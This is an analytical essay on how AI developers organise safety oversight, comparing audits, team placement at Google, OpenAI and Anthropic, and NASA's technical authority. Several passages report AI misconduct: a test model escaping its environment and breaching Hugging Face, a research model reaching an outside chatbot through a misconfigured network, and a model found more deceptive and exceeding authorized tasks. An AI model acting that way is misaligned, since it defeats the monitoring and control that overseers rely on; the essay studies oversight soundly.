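The outside checks that developers have commissioned so far are mostly narrower than an audit. Apollo looked for scheming in particular models. METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether someone could retrain one of its open models, gpt-oss-120b, to be dangerous. METR worked only from documents, and a review of that kind can show that a method is sensible but not that staff applied it properly.

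In 2025, Homewood and colleagues proposed something closer to an audit, in which a third party would review whether a developer complies with its own safety framework. Illinois will require a broadly similar yearly audit from 2028. Reviewers would still be checking a developer against its own commitments, so one with a weak framework could pass easily.

What outsiders find depends heavily on their access. In October 2026, METR reported that outside researchers with deep access had found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents, and OpenAI has since widened its monitoring. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic is willing to embed outside evaluators in the company. Embedded evaluators would see much more than annual visitors, but they would also make friends there and might gradually adopt the company's view of which risks matter, as some bank risk managers did.

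A board may get more advice than it can use when several groups report to it. Schuett describes "assurance fatigue", in which directors receive so many uncoordinated reports that gaps go unnoticed. He recommends that internal auditors and outside reviewers use the same terms, thresholds and lists of threats, share their test methods, and combine their reports where they can.

Shared terms are useful because a director can't compare two reports in which "high risk" means different things. Shared lists of threats are more doubtful, because reviewers who use the same list can miss the same threats, and the board may pay several groups for roughly the same opinion. A combined report can also hide disagreements that the directors need to know about. It would be safer for reviewers to agree on vocabulary, choose at least some of their tests separately, and put their disagreements on the first page.

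### The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

No common standard yet exists for who may call themselves an auditor of frontier AI, but three of the largest developers plan to create one. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind (Rubio-Licht, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, 2026).

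Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has yet explained what it could do to a company that broke the rules.

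The model is FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under the supervision of a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI companies wanted federal oversight too, but gave up on it for now after a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. Without that oversight, the comparison with FINRA makes the companies' arrangement sound more closely supervised than it is.

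李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the working group is still debating whether the planned safety organization should test models itself. A US government center already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubt that the center has enough resources. Meta and many open-source developers would probably escape the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry worry that the founders will write standards their competitors can't meet.

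Certification could still be useful, because a board hiring an auditor currently has little to go on except reputation. A certificate would at least show that the auditor had met some standard of skill, but it would not make the auditor independent. The new body could help with that by copying the Gujarat experiment: collecting a fee from each developer, assigning auditors itself and having a second team repeat some of their work. If developers go on choosing and paying their own auditors, a strict auditor may get few clients, even with a certificate.

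## Where OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have placed their safety teams

Until certified auditors start examining how AI developers govern safety, outsiders have to judge mainly from reorganizations and published policies. Google and OpenAI have both moved safety staff more than once since 2024. These moves provide only weak evidence for or against separating safety teams from the rest of the company, because outsiders see announcements and departures but seldom see which decisions changed as a result. If an evaluator in a new department persuades the builders to spend another month on safeguards, the public sees only a later release. Journalists also probably hear more from employees who dislike a reorganization than from those who think it helped.

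### Google's moves in opposite directions

In April 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put all the teams that build large AI models into Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. He also moved the Responsible AI teams there from Google Research, telling employees in *Building for our AI future* that he wanted them "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled".

This is the argument for integration. But Google had recently moved other responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety department, where it was spending more on testing and evaluations. So the company brought some safety staff closer to the builders and kept some of its testers elsewhere, which is roughly consistent with the arguments for both integration and independence. Safety may not have been the only motive. Pichai presented the whole reorganization as a way to simplify decisions and work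 faster, and a responsibility team that works close to the builders can also approve things more quickly.

In early August 2026, Demis Hassabis handed the daily running of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now oversees Gemini model development, frontier research and the Gemini app. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Sundar Pichai and Hassabis both told staff that the company's AI work was going well, and Pichai added that Google had to accelerate it. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move DeepMind's AI responsibility team into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that the team had about 90 people and that Google planned the move for early September.

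The team tests models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks, and studies how chatbots affect the people who use them. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarizes the Journal's reporting, says team members feared that they would lose independence and see less of what the Gemini developers were doing, which would make it harder to ask the right research questions. Google refused some members' requests to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind. It denied that its safety work would suffer, saying that many teams across the company work on safety and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would help them inform the safety of its models and products.

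A company that separates evaluators from builders usually gives up some closeness to gain some independence. The staff feared losing both, which is quite possible. The team may have moved from a boss who wants to launch the model to one who wants to reassure legislators, because global affairs lobbyists have to persuade governments that Google's models are safe. A finding that Gemini helps novices make weapons would make that job harder.

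A reasonable defense of the move is that global affairs doesn't build Gemini, so its managers should feel less pressure to meet a launch date. The new arrangement also seems closer to the optional route in the EU's code of practice, under which the executive in charge of risk assessments must not also run research or product development. Kavukcuoglu runs both, so a team reporting to him would not have fit. No public evidence shows that Google moved the team for this reason.

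Google's own reason is weaker. Testers who study different dangers need to talk to each other, but sharing a department doesn't give them access to an unfinished model. Pichai's 2024 explanation, that responsibility teams should be near where models are built, is still a good argument against moving them away.

The refused transfers suggest that some testers valued access to the models more than independence from the people who built them. They may also have worried about their careers, since a researcher in a lobbying division could find it harder to get another research job.

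The effect on Google's models isn't known. Google could provide some evidence by publishing, for each release, when the team first got the model and when it reported its results. If the team used to have six weeks and now has two, the staff were right to worry about access. The team's independence would be harder to measure, but it would help to know who writes the team leader's performance review and whether the leader can go to the board without asking the head of global affairs.

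### Teams that OpenAI dissolved

OpenAI has dissolved several safety-related teams. The best known was the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products.

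In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AI that matches human abilities. In February 2026 it disbanded Mission Alignment, a small team that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission, and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist.

None of these closed teams had the main job of checking releases. Superalignment did long-term research, AGI Readiness gave advice, and Mission Alignment mostly explained things. Their closures are therefore little evidence of how well OpenAI checks its models, although critics may be right when they cite them, as they often do, as evidence that the company cares less and less about safety.

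Superalignment is the most useful of these cases. The team had its own leaders, including a co-founder of the company, and a public promise of resources. By Leike's account, it still depended on others for computing power. If he is right, this separate team had less control over its work than the promise suggested. But Leike had just resigned in frustration, and his is only one side of the story. Integration may have given the remaining researchers easier access to computing power, because they could share the larger research teams' supply, or it may have let those teams' priorities crowd out safety work, but no public evidence shows which happened.

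### One vice president for research and safety

In July 2026 OpenAI put safety and research under one leader. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led the company's safety systems group since 2024, left, and Saachi Jain became the group's interim head. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research lead.

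Glaese now has the authority that defenders of integration want somebody to have. If evaluators find that a model is too helpful with dangerous biology, she can have the researchers change its training without negotiating with another department. But she also has to decide which takes priority when a research deadline conflicts with a safety test, and she has some influence over the careers of the people who run the tests. Her position would not fit the EU code's optional route if she is responsible for the risk assessments. OpenAI could still comply by giving the assessments to someone else, or by showing in another way that it has divided the duties properly.

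The merger can't explain the breach of Hugging Face that summer. OpenAI had begun treating the escape from its test environment as a security incident on July 5, five days before Wired reported the merger. The gaps in monitoring that allowed the escape therefore came from the earlier structure, in which safety had its own head. Defenders of integration might cite this as support, but if OpenAI had already placed safety under a research lead once before, the earlier structure may not have been very separate, and the merger may have changed less than the new job title suggests.

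The dispute over whether OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team began a few weeks later. According to the Financial Times, the company described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that nobody appears to have lost a job, but no single team now has a complete view of those risks.

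That seems to be the most serious objection to the change. A biology lead who works beside the people training the model will probably learn about problems sooner, but has less reason to look for dangers that also involve cybersecurity. Under the arrangement OpenAI describes, Jain is the first person to see the work of the biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement leads together, and she also runs a department. The Safety Advisory Group sees their combined work later.

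OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework lists a head of preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it. In August, a company spokesperson explaining who does the work did not mention a head of preparedness. This may have been an oversight, but if the position is vacant, OpenAI has lost a senior person responsible for comparing the dangers with each other.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

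OpenAI became more willing to delay its models after July, at least for a while, which is the opposite of what we would expect if integration made safety staff unable to resist the builders. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and restarted it on August 28, after setting new safety and security requirements. The company wrote that meeting its higher security standards had been very costly and had delayed its research.

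The better test came in September, when OpenAI reportedly dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters covered the decision on September 28 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Jain said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

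Jain, a safety chief whose department reports to a vice president of research, delivered a very unwelcome result, and the company acted on it. Heidecke's job had covered both training models to behave well and evaluating their dangers. If Jain's job also covers both, the result reflected badly on her own department. This is good evidence that integrated safety staff can stop a release.

But the case supports integration less than it first appears to:

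- Outsiders don't know who made the decision. Jain may have insisted on it, or the chief executive may have wanted it anyway.
- OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to be careful. Its models had broken into another company's systems only two months earlier, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.
- Customers would notice these faults. A model that deceives its users and goes beyond its instructions is a bad product, so commercial and safety reasons pointed the same way.

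The last point matters most, because the argument for separate safety teams is strongest for dangers that customers don't notice. It would be much better evidence that integrated evaluators can resist the pressure to launch if they made a similar decision about a model that testers liked and that behaved well, but that was slightly too capable in virology to release safely.

Earlier that month, on September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra under the same structure despite the model's Critical rating in cybersecurity, after significantly strengthening the protections against harmful cyberattacks, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The release may have been sensible, but the same structure led to both a release and a cancellation within four weeks, so an organization chart would not have helped anyone predict either decision.

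A comparison with Anthropic is also hard to interpret, because the companies differ in many ways besides where they place their safety staff. Days before OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may have had better safeguards, a safer model or too much confidence.

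### Who can stop a training run

In November 2026 OpenAI published an account of how it manages risk from training to release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese summary, reports that the Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage and that the board's safety committee oversees them. The word "may" leaves the company some freedom over whether the group reviews a decision. A mandatory review at every stage, including research, would be more useful against the sort of failure that led to the Hugging Face breach.

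Some of the engineering described in the account changes who has power over whom. OpenAI built a central system called the Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a way to stop the program. Safety staff could hardly have built it without close help from the engineers who run those computers, which supports the argument for integration. But it is also a check that individual researchers don't control, which is what advocates of separation want.

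An incident at OpenAI on September 20 shows why the person who gives the order to stop work matters as much as the monitoring system. A research model found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot through a badly configured part of the network. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. If this was a top-priority alert, staff missed the company's 30-minute deadline for ruling out danger or pausing the work by about two hours.

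The software worked, but people caused a delay. OpenAI's safety, security and research teams all receive the top-priority alerts, so each may wait for another to act, as critics of the three lines model would expect. The researchers also have a reason to hope that the alarm is false. OpenAI now stops a research job automatically if its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This takes the decision away from anyone with an interest in continuing, and probably makes oversight more independent than a new reporting line would. However, it works only for events that someone thought of in advance.

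After the incident, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. This pause was already under way when the news about GPT-6.1 Astra came out, and it may have made an October release easier to give up.

Anyone at OpenAI can propose that the company publicly disclose a safety incident. If people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This is better than leaving the choice to the team that caused the incident, but the company's leaders appoint the group's members, and they may not want to publish an embarrassing incident before a share sale.

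The safety committee of OpenAI's board is supposed to be free from commercial pressure. It belongs to the nonprofit that oversees the company. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it agreed that the directors of its new for-profit company would consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, in safety decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has criticized the restructuring, calls this concession crucial but writes that the committee "supposedly" has the power to halt a release.

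Moving a safety team can't solve the problem that the whole company, including its board, may want the release. The rule addresses that problem, but a director who ignores the share price can still make a bad decision after a briefing from an executive who takes it into account.

### Who assesses risk, who decides and who hears complaints

Safety frameworks are more informative than announcements about team moves, because companies have to state in them who is responsible for what. Companies also change these frameworks often. The arrangements below for Google and Anthropic come from 2025 versions, which both companies have since updated.

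| Company | Who assesses the risk | Who decides | Who hears complaints that staff broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Evaluators under the head of safety, with review by the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or someone they name; the board can reverse the decision | The company, through a general policy for raising concerns |
| Google | Teams that test models against the framework's thresholds | Senior councils, such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council | An anonymous channel that California law requires |
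| Anthropic | Internal teams that write reports on abilities and safeguards | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the board if the complaint is about the officer |

OpenAI's lawyers help decide when the company's governance framework needs to change, and they oversee the changes. A separate board at its Irish subsidiary oversees the risks for the purposes of European rules. OpenAI must also record why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that judgment might no longer hold. This record would be useful to an auditor because it shows what the people who approved a model believed at the time, which makes it harder for them to claim later that they had always had doubts.

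Anthropic gives one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, unusual authority. Under the 2025 policy, the officer and the chief executive together approve decisions about training and release. The officer also makes sure the safety work has enough resources and interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear. Before a release that depends on such a decision, the two share the decision, the evidence and any feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

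This position is strong but not independent. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer, so he had a large stake in the research whose risks he was supposed to judge. The arrangement is a lot like Glaese's at OpenAI, though it has attracted much less criticism, perhaps because Anthropic never had to announce a merger. Anyone who thinks OpenAI's structure is dangerous has reason to doubt Anthropic's too.

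Another problem is that employees' anonymous reports of possible policy breaches go to the officer, the same person who approved the release. To address this, Anthropic promised to protect employees from retaliation and to give them a way to take a complaint to members of the board if it concerned the officer's own conduct. That helps in clear cases, such as a claim that the officer ignored a failed test, but less so when an employee thinks a whole team ran its tests too late, because the officer may share the blame without being the subject of the complaint.

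Anthropic's best protection is probably the Trust, which can request an outside review of one of the company's Risk Reports. The reviewer could ask whether the officer's two jobs had affected a decision. But that question would be worth asking only after an awkward finding, and the reviewer would still rely on Anthropic for much of the evidence.

Google relies more on committees. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, several councils could approve the company's plan for a model that had come close to a dangerous threshold. Some belonged to DeepMind and one to Google's Trust and Safety department, so people outside the laboratory could take part. But a council is harder to hold responsible than a chief executive, and Google's executives could blame a council as bankers once blamed committees. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) introduced the third version of the framework,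 and the company updated it in April 2026.

Google also moved about 90 of its safety staff within the company a few months after the April update. If these staff no longer have enough access to the models they evaluate, the councils will make worse decisions, even if Google chose the councils' members well.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to let employees who assess catastrophic risks report dangers anonymously inside the company, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. An evaluator in global affairs could use this channel, but the law covers only specific and substantial dangers and breaches of its own rules. An evaluator whose only complaint is that the Gemini team now answers emails more slowly would find it hard to show either.

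## Placing safety staff with builders while keeping their reporting separate

An evaluator can work in the team that trains a model, attending its meetings and reading its logs, while a manager outside the team sets the evaluator's pay and receives the findings. This arrangement could let the evaluator know the team's work well and still report on it candidly. It could also fail in ways that full integration or full separation would not.

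### Four steps to stopping a flaw

To stop a flaw, somebody has to see evidence of it, recognize that it is dangerous, and report it to a person with the power to respond, who then has to act. The chance of stopping the flaw is the product of the probabilities of these four steps, each given that the earlier steps have happened. The numbers below are invented.

| Step | Staff embedded with the builders | Staff in a separate department | Embedded staff with separate reporting |
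|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Recognized | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Reported | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Acted on | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Flaw stopped | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.40 |

Embedded staff see more problems because they hear the engineers' doubts before anyone writes them down, and they recognize more because they know how the model normally behaves. But they are less likely to report them if their boss wants the launch. Separate reporting removes most of that pressure. The table lists 0.8 for reporting under this arrangement instead of 0.9 because an embedded evaluator still has to work with colleagues the report annoys. The last step is the same in every arrangement because the same executives decide what to do.

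Fairly small changes to the numbers change the ranking. If the separate department gets its own access to the training logs, so that it sees 70% of flaws and recognizes 70% of those, it stops 31% of all flaws, more than the ordinary embedded team. The embedded team also falls behind the original separate department if it reports less than 37.5% of the flaws it recognizes. The mixed arrangement comes last, stopping only 17%, if its two bosses each leave the response to the other and the chance of action falls to 0.3.

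The table is more useful for deciding what to fix. Adding 0.1 to the lowest number always helps most. For the embedded team, raising the chance of reporting flaws from 0.5 to 0.6 stops 20% more of them, while raising the chance of seeing them from 0.9 to 1.0 stops only about 11% more. A company with embedded staff should therefore probably improve its reporting lines first, and one with a separate department should start with access. Neither change makes executives more willing to act, which depends on things like a veto or a board that reads the reports.

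### The loss of Columbia

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its way home, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA responded after seeing the strike on the launch videos. A team of engineers asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the images that could have shown it. They estimated the damage with a model designed for debris about 400 times smaller. Engineers at two NASA centers exchanged worried emails that never reached the managers in charge of the mission. A 40-minute briefing on the damage was shortened to three minutes at the managers' meeting.

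Safety staff were in the groups that discussed the foam but said little. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed this mainly on their dependence on the shuttle program. Programs bought safety services from NASA's centers, so the shuttle program paid the people who were supposed to check it and decided how much checking to buy. One division chief at Johnson Space Center represented the center, the shuttle program and NASA headquarters at critical points in the safety process. Before each launch, this person ran a review for headquarters that partly covered the chief's own work.

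The board also found that system safety engineering, which looks for dangers in how the parts of a system interact, was separate from mainstream engineering and too weak to influence design. In meetings, safety staff could either approve the engineers' analysis or argue against people who almost always had more information. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld add in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident* that NASA had put system safety in its quality assurance organization, which engineers often held in low regard.

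NASA had therefore combined the weaknesses of both arrangements. With the invented numbers above, safety staff who see and recognize as few flaws as a separate department does, and report as small a share of them as an embedded team does, would stop about one flaw in ten.

The danger from the foam is more obvious now than it was then. It had been coming off for 20 years, as Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld point out, and was one of thousands of known hazards for which NASA had granted waivers. Better safety staff might not have singled it out before the launch. But after the strike, a safety engineer with a budget and standing could have insisted on the pictures.

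After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA tried to make its safety staff independent by creating a safety office at headquarters whose head reported to the NASA administrator. But the safety offices at the centers, which did most of the checking, still got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. Congress's auditors warned about this in 1990, but NASA did not change it. An AI developer could make the same mistake by appointing a chief risk officer who reports to the board while still funding its evaluators from the research department's budget.

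### The technical authority

The board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements. Only this authority could waive them. It would also analyze hazards across the whole shuttle, decide which events counted as anomalies, and verify that the shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

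The proposal gives engineering decisions to people outside the program rather than adding more inspectors. The board took the idea partly from the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, where the engineers in charge of technical requirements are also responsible for safety. By then, the Navy had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident.

Another of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's models is closer to embedding. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks rockets for the US Air Force, follows each one from its design requirements until after the flight, and is free of schedule and cost pressure. According to the board, 2.9% of the launches the corporation checked failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches. The Air Force may also have bought more reliable rockets or spent more on each launch, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the checking.

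NASA first gave the new authority to individual experts, whom it called technical warrant holders. Each was responsible for either an engineering discipline or a system such as the orbiter. Headquarters paid for their work from a common pool. They had the same authority as program managers on questions of human safety. They relied on "trusted agents", engineers around NASA who gathered and analyzed information for them.

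In 2006 NASA began moving this authority into its existing engineering departments. The engineers who supported a project would exercise it, but they would report through the heads of the NASA centers, and their chain of command would meet the program's only at the administrator. This is close to the mixed arrangement in the table. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* later described three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and health.

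Michael Griffin, the administrator who made the change, defended the two chains in *The Role of Governance* (Griffin, 2013), a column for NASA's magazine. Program managers want to finish on time and within budget, and engineers want to do things perfectly whatever the cost. Griffin argues that if both groups share a chain of command, one aim will dominate, to the detriment of the project or the institution. His example is the shuttle flight STS-121 in 2006. Program managers decided to launch, but others appealed because foam might still come off the tank. The disagreement went up to Griffin, who chose to launch, and the crew returned safely.

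Griffin was judging his own system, and a safe landing doesn't prove his decision was right, since shuttles had also landed safely after many earlier foam strikes. The case does show the reporting line working, because the person in charge knew about the objection before the launch. That had not happened with the engineers' emails about Columbia.

All 22 shuttle flights after Columbia returned safely, but this is weak evidence that NASA's reorganization made them safer. At the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, 22 flights in a row would be safe about two-thirds of the time. NASA had also made physical changes to reduce foam loss.

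### Leveson's assessment

Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld hold that system safety needs independence from project management "but not engineering", a direct link to decision-makers, and direct communication with most of the organization. An AI developer that followed this advice would keep its evaluators close to the researchers but outside the control of whoever sets the release date. This is difficult at a company where the same person leads the research and sets the date.

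NASA asked Leveson's group to look for ways the warrant system could fail. In their analysis, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005), in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, listed 250 risks of four general types:

- The authority approves something unsafe.
- It forbids something safe, and loses support.
- It takes so long that its decision no longer matters.
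- It decides well, but the decision has too little effect on the design.

The last of these is easy to overlook. Even if an evaluator has a perfect reporting line and the chief executive agrees with every finding, the model may not change because nobody assigned an engineer to retrain it.

Dulac and colleagues also built a computer simulation of the shuttle program and ran it 200 times, varying their assumptions about the authority by up to 30%. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time, though its influence slowly declined as people came to see safety as a solved problem. In the others it gained influence quickly and then collapsed. Once it had lost credibility, giving it more resources after an accident did little good.

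The simulation's results follow from the researchers' assumptions about how people behave, so they can't show how likely NASA was to succeed. But they give a plausible reason to fund a new safety function properly from the start. If a company begins with three overworked evaluators and promises to hire more later, the builders may have learned to ignore the evaluators by then.

### Starliner

Twenty years later, NASA again had trouble hearing dissent. In 2024, thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA brought the capsule home empty, and the astronauts returned on another spacecraft. Investigators interviewed 66 people, from engineers to senior managers. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), some felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The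 Columbia board had criticized the same reversal of the burden of proof.

The investigators traced the failure partly to NASA's early "hands-off approach", which left it knowing too little about the spacecraft. They also blamed a culture that accepted more risk because NASA wanted two companies able to carry crews. NASA was therefore too committed to the program to doubt it. Still, the people who worried about the return flight got the safer outcome.

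NASA's case suggests that a separate chain of command needs constant upkeep. In February 2026, the agency's outside safety panel listed technical authority among NASA's biggest challenges. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* reports that the panel wants technical authority to have assured independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, adequate resources and lasting support from leaders.

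### More danger, more distance

Engineers in other industries decide how independent a checker must be by asking how much depends on the system. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels. A level 1 system may fail up to one time in ten when the plant needs it, and a level 4 system no more than one time in 10,000. The standard requires a functional safety assessment, in which someone judges whether the system is safe enough, and the assessor's minimum distance from the designers increases with the level:

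| Safety integrity level | Who must assess the system, at a minimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person who did not work on it |
| 2 | Such a person, or a separate department in harder cases |
| 3 | A separate department, or a separate organization in harder cases |
| 4 | A separate organization |

A case is harder if, for example, the design is new or complex, or the company has little experience with similar designs. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* explains that the highest level that any part of the system requires determines how independent the assessor must be.

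Under the standard, a unit inside the same company can count as a separate organization if the developers don't control its management and resources, according to guidance reproduced by Omron, a maker of industrial controls. A small firm may have to hire an outsider even where the standard requires only an independent person. ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for cars, similarly requires that the assessor of the most dangerous functions, such as brakes, be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority over the release.

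These rules apply only to the assessor, so the company can still put other safety engineers on the design team. The assessor can also start before the project is finished. Intertek (2026), which sells such assessments, describes reviewing a project at each stage of its development.

An AI developer could adopt the same principle. A colleague from another project might check a minor update to a chatbot. A separate department would test any model near OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology, and an outside organization would test any model near "Critical". The company would then not have to arrange maximum separation for every release.

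However, the designer of a shutdown system knows how dangerous the chemicals are before choosing an assessor, whereas an AI developer learns how dangerous a model is from the evaluation. If the builders run the first tests and find little danger, the company may never call in the more independent assessor. It would be safer to choose the assessor according to what the model might plausibly be able to do, given its size and training, and to relax the requirement only after an independent test.

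The standards reflect agreement among experienced engineers, not experimental evidence that distant assessors find more flaws. Greater distance should help with the reporting step but may reduce what the assessor sees. A developer that has outsiders assess its most dangerous model would need to give them unusually deep access, despite the security risk.

### Ethics staff in product teams

Before technology companies had safety frameworks, they tried embedding responsible-AI staff, who worked on problems such as bias and privacy. These staff often relied on persuading product teams that didn't report to them. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organizations on four continents. Many described companies that acted only in response to outside pressure, such as bad press.

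*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) drew on 25 interviews and found that product launches took priority over ethics, that ethical improvements were hard to express in the metrics companies rewarded, and that frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships staff relied on. Employees who raised problems often took considerable personal risk, especially those from marginalized groups.

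These staff had some of the access that embedding provides, but little protection when they used it. The reorganizations in the complaint also resemble the moves at Google and OpenAI. An embedded evaluator learns a lot through informal contacts, which a reorganization can break within a week.

Both studies are small and give only the staff's side. A product manager might have said that some of the concerns were vague or came too late. The studies are also dated, because the staff they describe mostly had no written thresholds to cite, while an evaluator at a frontier developer today can argue that a result triggers a published commitment. A similar study of those evaluators would be more useful, particularly if it compared people whose pay is controlled by the research department with people whose pay is set elsewhere.

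### Two bosses

Dual reporting, in which one person answers to two managers, can leave people unsure who is in charge. The Columbia board complained that the several roles of the division chief at Johnson Space Center confused authority "in a manner that almost defies explanation". But that chief worked for the program while also checking it for headquarters. An evaluator's two managers can avoid this confusion by agreeing which decisions each of them makes.

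Suppose the research lead decides which version of a model the evaluator works on and when, and the head of evaluations decides how to test it, when a result is final, and what the evaluator is paid. If the evaluator finds that the model is surprisingly good at virology, both bosses receive the result the same day. The research lead may ask for a second run but may not hold back the first result. If the two bosses disagree about what it means, the chief executive has three days to decide, and the release stays on hold until then.

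Without the hold, delay usually favors the research lead, who can win by arguing with the other boss until the launch date arrives. It also matters how control over pay is divided, as some Boeing engineers found when they got new supervisors after the 737 MAX crashes.

Dual reporting will still cause friction, and the chief executive will soon lose patience if the company sends every disagreement to them. Griffin expected appeals only for substantial disagreements that lower levels could not resolve.

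### Capture from within

Safety staff who work beside builders every day may come to think like them. The Columbia board worried about this at Kennedy Space Center, where quality inspectors belonged to the department that prepared the shuttles and might become too "familiar" with the work they checked.

An independent body can also lose its independence without anyone deciding to end it. In 1981 NASA set up a panel of safety staff to review new hazards on the shuttle. According to Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, the shuttle program first asked to send advisers. After a few years its representatives became members, and then began to take leadership roles. By 2000 they outnumbered the safety engineers, one of them chaired the panel in violation of NASA's own rules, and responsibility for the panel had passed to the program. The panel could by then review only problems outside past experience,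 so it didn't review the foam, which NASA had classified as familiar.

Capture could cancel the advantage of the mixed arrangement. If friendship with the builders lowers an embedded evaluator's chance of recognizing a danger from 0.8 to 0.5, and of reporting it from 0.8 to 0.6, the arrangement stops 19% of flaws, the same as the separate department. A separate reporting line does little to help when an evaluator has sincerely come to share the builders' view.

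Moving evaluators to a different team every year or two would help, though some knowledge would be lost. Back-checks like those in Gujarat, in which someone independent repeats some of the measurements, would also help. If the embedded evaluator's readings are consistently lower than the back-checks, the company has found the problem without accusing anyone of bad faith.

### Too few experts

With the table's numbers, having both an embedded team and a separate one, rather than compromising between them, stops slightly fewer flaws than the mixed arrangement and takes twice as many people. The embedded team reports 36% of flaws and the separate team 27%. If their misses are statistically independent, together they report 53%. Executives act on 70% of reports, so the company stops 37% of flaws, compared with 40% under the mixed arrangement. The real figure would probably be lower than 37%,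 since the two teams would tend to miss the same flaws.

The mixed arrangement also strains the experts, because they have two jobs. Dulac and colleagues noticed that NASA's warrant holders had protection from budget and schedule pressure but their trusted agents did not. The agents still had project work to do, and they supplied much of the information the warrant holders used to make decisions. An embedded evaluator who also helps debug the model before a deadline would be in the same position. Setting aside part of the evaluator's week for safety work would help only if the research lead couldn't reclaim that time during a launch.

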